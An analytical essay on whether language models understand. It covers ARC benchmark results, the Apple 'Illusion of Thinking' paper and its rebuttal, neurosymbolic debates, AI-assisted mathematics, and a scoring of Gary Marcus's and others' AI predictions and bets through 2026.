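In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test intelligence separately from accumulated skill. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every task has a different rule, so memorising solutions should not help.

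LLMs did badly on the ARC test for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o about 5%. In June 2024 Chollet said that LLMs would not lead to AGI and that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he did not consider o3 to be AGI and noted that it still failed some very easy tasks. OpenAI had trained this version on part of the public task set, which may have helped it with the format, though not with the hidden rules.

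Chollet gave up the view that systems built on LLMs could not handle novelty, but he still held that scaling pre-training would not give them that ability. The evidence favours this second view, since as late as March 2026 models that did not reason at length still did poorly on the original test.

Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex. In the annual contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, rules and goal, and is scored on how many actions it takes compared with people. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026.

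That lasted about six months. In July, the best official score was still only 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the weakness to the testing set-up. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning, and condense it when it grew too long, tripled the score. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning. With its reasoning kept, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

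A high score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Melanie Mitchell wrote in 2022 that language models mostly lacked humanlike concepts. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles similar to ARC's but simpler, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when the grids were given as text, but their stated rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended idea far less often than people's did. When the grids were given as images, accuracy fell sharply, though many of the rules were still right, so accuracy alone could also understate a model's ability. Mitchell had come to accept that models can match people on such tasks, but she doubted that they use the same concepts. This evidence is limited because a model may not have used the rule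 it stated.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that an experimenter can make steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the moves.

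Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both collapsed past a certain difficulty. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks but almost never with ten. As puzzles neared the difficulty where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter workings, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

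Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper that listed Claude as a co-author. He made two objections:

- **Output limits.** Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves instead, and they could write one.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three there is no solution, yet the Apple team had marked the models wrong.

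The second objection is correct, and those results should not count. The first explains fewer of the failures than it seems to. At roughly ten tokens (pieces of text) a move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, and Claude had 64,000. Neither objection explains why Claude failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The Apple team suspected that the puzzle had rarely appeared in its training data. This is the same weakness that the SCAN test found in 2017 in far less capable systems.

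Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also easier in one respect, because the program appears in many textbooks. Still, a person who can write it but loses track around move 300 of the puzzle has not shown a lack of understanding. The programs are good evidence of understanding in the sense of grasping the rule. The models of 2025 did fail to carry out the rule reliably without aids, but if understanding required that, most people would fail too.

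### Hybrids, or deep learning extended?

Lawsen's programs raise the question of what deserves credit when a model succeeds by writing and running code. Marcus credits symbol manipulation. On 31 March 2026, part of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April, Marcus singled out a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which he described as a big IF-THEN structure straight out of classical AI. He wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling, and called this "massive vindication". In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he added that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and is obviously not AGI.

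The leaked file shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional software, but not how much of its performance comes from that software. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same model without the software, or with the same software around a weaker model. The definition of a hybrid is also very wide. One reader replied to Marcus that OpenAI had surrounded GPT-3 with symbolic checks too, such as simple string matching to catch forbidden content. If such checks are enough to make a system a hybrid, then GPT-3 was one, and the critics need to revise their case against it.

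Others describe reasoning models as deep learning taken further. When o3 appeared, Chollet guessed that it searched through possible solutions written in ordinary language, much as a game program searches through moves. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that o3's predecessor, o1, was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning. The programs that check answers during such training are symbolic, but the training changes the model's connections, and the programs are not part of the finished model.

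ARC comes closer to a fair comparison, and hybrid systems have succeeded on it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with some reruns at a higher effort setting, though the model's weights did not change. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 with agents that write and test programs. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger's symbolic solver scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks without a neural network, and scored higher when combined with a neural solver.

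Then Astra scored 99.9% without a code interpreter. ARC Prize found that it had invented its own shorthand for the games, with compact rules, coordinates and ordered plans. Marcus had said since the 1990s that a system needs symbols and rules, and Astra does use them. He had also said that designers would have to build in the machinery for them, but Astra learned to use them through training. Mathematics offers similar evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, worked in a formal language with a proof checker. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

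### The mathematics of 2026

By 2026, AI models were solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI lists the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, among the problems GPT-5.6 Sol solved. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI.

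Hofstadter wrote in 2022 that GPT-3 answered well when the answer was already in public text. That cannot explain these results, because no text contained the answers. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann rejected the broader claim that memorised patterns explain LLMs' behaviour. They think this claim confuses the simple goal of training, predicting text, with the abilities a network may develop to meet it.

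Critics can keep two of their positions. Marcus predicted in 2025 that reasoning models would do best where a program can check the answer, and mathematics is the clearest case. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem but scored 7.78% on puzzle games that untrained people can finish. Letting it keep its reasoning tripled its score, but it was still far behind those people. Critics can also keep the argument from meaning. A proof concerns relations among symbols and needs no contact with the things words refer to, so mathematics is a poor place to look for evidence of such contact.

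### How recent papers define understanding

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, defines understanding as a mapping between words and concepts, and argues that text cannot supply it. He imagines two communities in worlds so different that they share no concepts. By chance, their languages have the same written words and the same probabilities for which word follows which. An LLM trained on one community's text could not tell which world the words were about, so he concludes that it understands neither. The coincidence is the weak step, because Nissani says only that it is possible, and the more a body of text describes, the fewer worlds could have produced it. He must also assume that a system that cannot determine what its words refer to understands nothing, including how the things described relate to one another.

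Case and Danger equate understanding with compression. By their definition, a system understands some data when it finds a short program that reproduces it, so understanding is measurable and a matter of degree. Astra's shorthand would be evidence that it understands, while the surface rules in Mitchell's study would be evidence against the models that gave them whenever a shorter, more general rule was available. The definition does not require a body, senses or experience, so it will not satisfy anyone who shares Bender's objection.

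A third approach looks at why people attribute understanding to others. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that nobody observes understanding directly, even in other people, and that we attribute it because this lets us predict what someone will do without knowing how their brain works. They ask when it would be reasonable to treat LLMs the same way. Keller and Eisenmann likewise want to leave room for machine cognition without pretending that it resembles ours. ARC Prize already uses the word this way, in quotation marks, in its report on Astra, writing that once a leading model "understands" how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

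## 2022–2026: How Gary Marcus's predictions have scored

People can score a forecast about what AI will do without agreeing on what understanding is, as long as the forecast has a date and a threshold. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* had neither, so Marcus's critics and supporters have scored different versions of it. The title suggests that progress was about to stop, while the text makes several narrower claims. Most of these claims get a different score on a strict reading, which holds Marcus to the bold version, than on a generous one, which holds him to the weakest version he could reasonably have meant.

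### The wall, claim by claim

**Diminishing returns from pre-training.** Read strictly, the essay said in March 2022 that larger models were about to stop improving much. That soon proved wrong, as OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates that August. Marcus himself counts GPT-4 as a "huge advance" in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, his February 2025 report card on the essay. He adds that in 2022 he was agnostic about how many more leaps were coming, which is more consistent with the essay's text than with its title.

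On the generous reading, Marcus predicted that pre-training would bring smaller and smaller gains until companies needed another method, and this has held up well. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-4 by common estimates. It was better than GPT-4 but not clearly better than OpenAI's reasoning models, and the large gains that followed relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Marcus noted that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had begun describing scaling laws almost exactly as the essay did. But the scaling law of 2020 already implied diminishing returns, so Marcus's forecast added only that they would soon matter in practice. That happened at least one generation of models later than he predicted.

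The report card also says that there had been only one across-the-board leap since the essay and that GPT-5 had still not been released. GPT-5 came out that August, and GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 a year later.

**Persistent hallucination.** Marcus was right if this prediction is read generously, to mean that models would go on presenting falsehoods as fact. His example in February 2025 was Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It had apparently made up many of the numbers in a much-praised paper on tariffs. He also cited the chemist Derek Lowe, who found that its errors came in the same confident style as everything else, so a reader had to know the subject already to catch them. In September 2026 Marcus still listed not making things up as something people can usually do and machines struggle with. A stricter reading, that hallucination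 would stay too common for serious use, can't be scored because he never gave a rate.

The claim that deep learning's **reasoning is unreliable** has aged worst. Models still make reasoning errors, and the report card mentions tests by Colin Fraser in which Deep Research made errors about which athletes had played for which teams and when. But the essay gave arithmetic as an example of what deep learning could not do reliably, and by 2026 models were proving open conjectures. Marcus can still say that reasoning is weaker where no program can check the answer, as he predicted in 2025, but this is much narrower than his 2022 claim.

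**The need for hybrids.** Read strictly, Marcus's prediction is that a system can't reason well unless its designers build symbolic machinery into it. Astra's ARC score without a code interpreter counts against this. Read more generously, the prediction is that networks work better alongside conventional software, which is true of many of the best systems. Marcus also counts DeepSeek's R1 as evidence for hybrids, because its training used a "rule-based reward system" to check some answers. But as with other reasoning models, those rules are not part of the finished model.

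**No AGI from LLMs alone.** In a February 2025 Fortune column, Marcus estimated that about half a trillion dollars had been invested on the premise that LLMs alone would lead to AGI. He is right so far in the narrow sense that no model trained only to predict text has become AGI. Few people now argue that such a model will, and the open question is whether systems built on LLMs can. The narrow claim doesn't settle that question, and the broader claim that nothing built on an LLM will ever be AGI has no deadline by which to judge it.

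Marcus judged the essay "bang on" in most respects and conceded only that it "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". That concession is larger than he makes it sound, because Deep Research is an LLM with more training and some tools, and much of the argument between him and his critics was about how far such a system could go.

### Outside checks

The week after Marcus published a new batch of ChatGPT failures in February 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd tried the same questions on o1, which was then available for $20 a month. Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, an older model without the reasoning training. Asked for a table of every US state with its population, area and median income, GPT-4o left some states out. o1 listed all fifty and could also add a column for population density. Marcus had also asked for the number of vowels in the names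 of Canadian provinces. Todd asked about US states instead, and o1 answered correctly.

Todd showed that Marcus was criticising a model that was no longer the best available, but he couldn't show how often o1 was wrong because he retested only failures. Davis and Marcus had objected when Alexander did the same in 2022. Todd also said the tables probably still contained some mistakes.

Marcus made seven predictions for 2024, claimed to have got all seven right, and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better described what had happened.

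| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucination | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of 7, though Habryka thought a fair judge might give 4 or, at a stretch, 5. Marcus called the exercise uncharitable. He replied that trying AI does not count as adopting it, and that many companies had tried it without getting the returns they expected. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, the model he had named as his yardstick, which was not released in 2024.

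Marcus has a point about GPT-5. In January 2024 forecasters on one question put the chance of its release within the year at 76%, so he went against the crowd and was right. But the prediction begins with "no massive advance", and in December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, whose ARC score even Chollet called a breakthrough. Half a point seems fair, which would bring the total to 3.75. Habryka's zero for adoption is also debatable, because "modest lasting adoption" could mean that adoption would be modest or that only a modest part of it would last.

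David Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* is the largest check and also the least reliable. It covers 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus wrote between May 2022 and March 2026. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims, and no person verified the verdicts. In a discussion on frontpage, Goldblatt said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucination were scored as supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble were scored as contradicted. He thought Marcus did best on specific technical faults. The evidence went against Marcus most on his "hitting a wall" claims, but he made them more and more often.

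Goldblatt acknowledged that the main dataset records no evidence for individual verdicts and called it closer to a first draft. Readers also found that many of the "supported" claims are hard to get wrong, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. An overall percentage therefore depends heavily on how many easy claims Marcus made. It also depends on language models to judge claims about whether language models are reliable.

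### The image bet

The best-known bet in this dispute was between Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor, and did not involve Marcus. In June 2022 Alexander wrote that DALL-E 2's trouble with complicated prompts would probably go away after a few months of research. Vitor thought the failures showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and that fixing them might take something close to full AI. He also reminded Alexander of an earlier forecast that language models would have 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, which had not happened.

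They bet $100 on five prompts, to be tried on the best image model of 1 June 2025:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
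- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

These prompts test compositionality, because a model can draw every item and still combine them wrongly, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. DALL-E 2 got none right. In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, a post on Astral Codex Ten that scored Google's Imagen at three out of five. Imagen did not produce images of people, so he had used robots instead, and one of the three pictures he counted as successes showed a robot identifiable as a farmer only by its small hat. Readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, had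 his staff judge the pictures, and Alexander withdrew his claim after they accepted only the one of the cat.

Forecasters were also too optimistic at the time. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the answer was no. Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five in January 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try on 1 June 2025, and that Gwern agreed Alexander had won.

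In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but disputed Alexander's claim that the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He argued that prompts published in 2022 could have ended up in the training data, or that a company could have trained specifically for them. He then asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

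Marcus's own tests weaken the suggestion of memorisation. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene he had made up, with a scientist holding a blue frisbee that had a red basketball on it, and Marcus called the model markedly better than DALL-E 2. The improvement therefore extended beyond the five published prompts, but not to harder ones. Alexander found the same limit when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared it to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he could not prove this. Marcus made a new prediction that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

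### The tests for 2027 and 2029

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet against him in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced a larger stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk did not take the bet.

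Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is still open, but forecasters expect him to lose. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also lists a forecast of 96% that AI will complete more than two of the five older tasks before 2030, with 99% for the novel task and 90% for the proof task.

The bet named in that title is harder for AI to win. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to it with Marcus on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

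- follow a new film, including when to laugh
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it

Two of the tasks, writing a persuasive legal brief without invented cases and writing the 10,000 lines of code, require expert-level work. The last four are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and convert proofs. The first three of these must be done with little or no human involvement.

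If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not any doubt of Marcus's. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has done it.

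The threshold favours Marcus. A system that did everything except the book, the screenplay and the discovery would score seven, and Brundage would lose. Marcus could therefore win even if AI could do most of what an educated adult can do at a desk. In an early Metaculus forecast, 54 people gave him an 83% chance of winning.

On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He didn't assess the tasks individually, and the count looks too low if the test is whether AI can do them. Later that month, ARC Prize published Astra's score on unfamiliar games, which is good evidence that AI can do the video-game task, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones. The amended terms for the proof task suggest twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures allowed. AI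 systems produced long computer-checked proofs in 2026, but that is not quite the same task. The judges may also have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a scientific discovery, and how much people contributed to it. Judging whether writing is prize-level depends on taste, and Marcus can fairly say that nobody has shown AI can produce it.

*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's forecast for the bet's first year, which was that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. By his own later count, he was right.

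### The financial forecast

In August 2023 Marcus began warning that generative AI might turn out to be a financial "dud". This warning is separate from his claims about understanding, because a system can make or lose money regardless of how much it understands.

His forecasts of price wars and strong competition were good. The collapse he predicted had not come by the summer of 2026, when Marcus (2026), in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, still expected it "sooner or later". That forecast has no deadline, so it cannot be proved wrong. AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reported on 13 November that the chipmaker Nvidia was down 29% in six months and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. He thought it looked like a bubble popping, but admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". Even if the fall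 continues, his timing was wrong, because anyone who had sold AI shares on his first warning would have missed three years of growth.

### The enthusiasts' forecasts

Enthusiasts have missed too, often with more specific dates. In 2016, Hinton predicted that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years and advised against training new radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Even if the forecast is read generously, as a claim about interpreting scans that was wrong only about timing, the advice depended on that timing.

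In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus says in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that Musk did not reply. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus says that Musk has simply moved the date, which is mostly fair, although the new forecast leaves out physical work.

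The Ledger's other verdicts are similar. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one came true, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among the other four, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by then. The site tracks the "loudest" predictions, though, so its sample leans towards bold ones. A more careful forecast was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.
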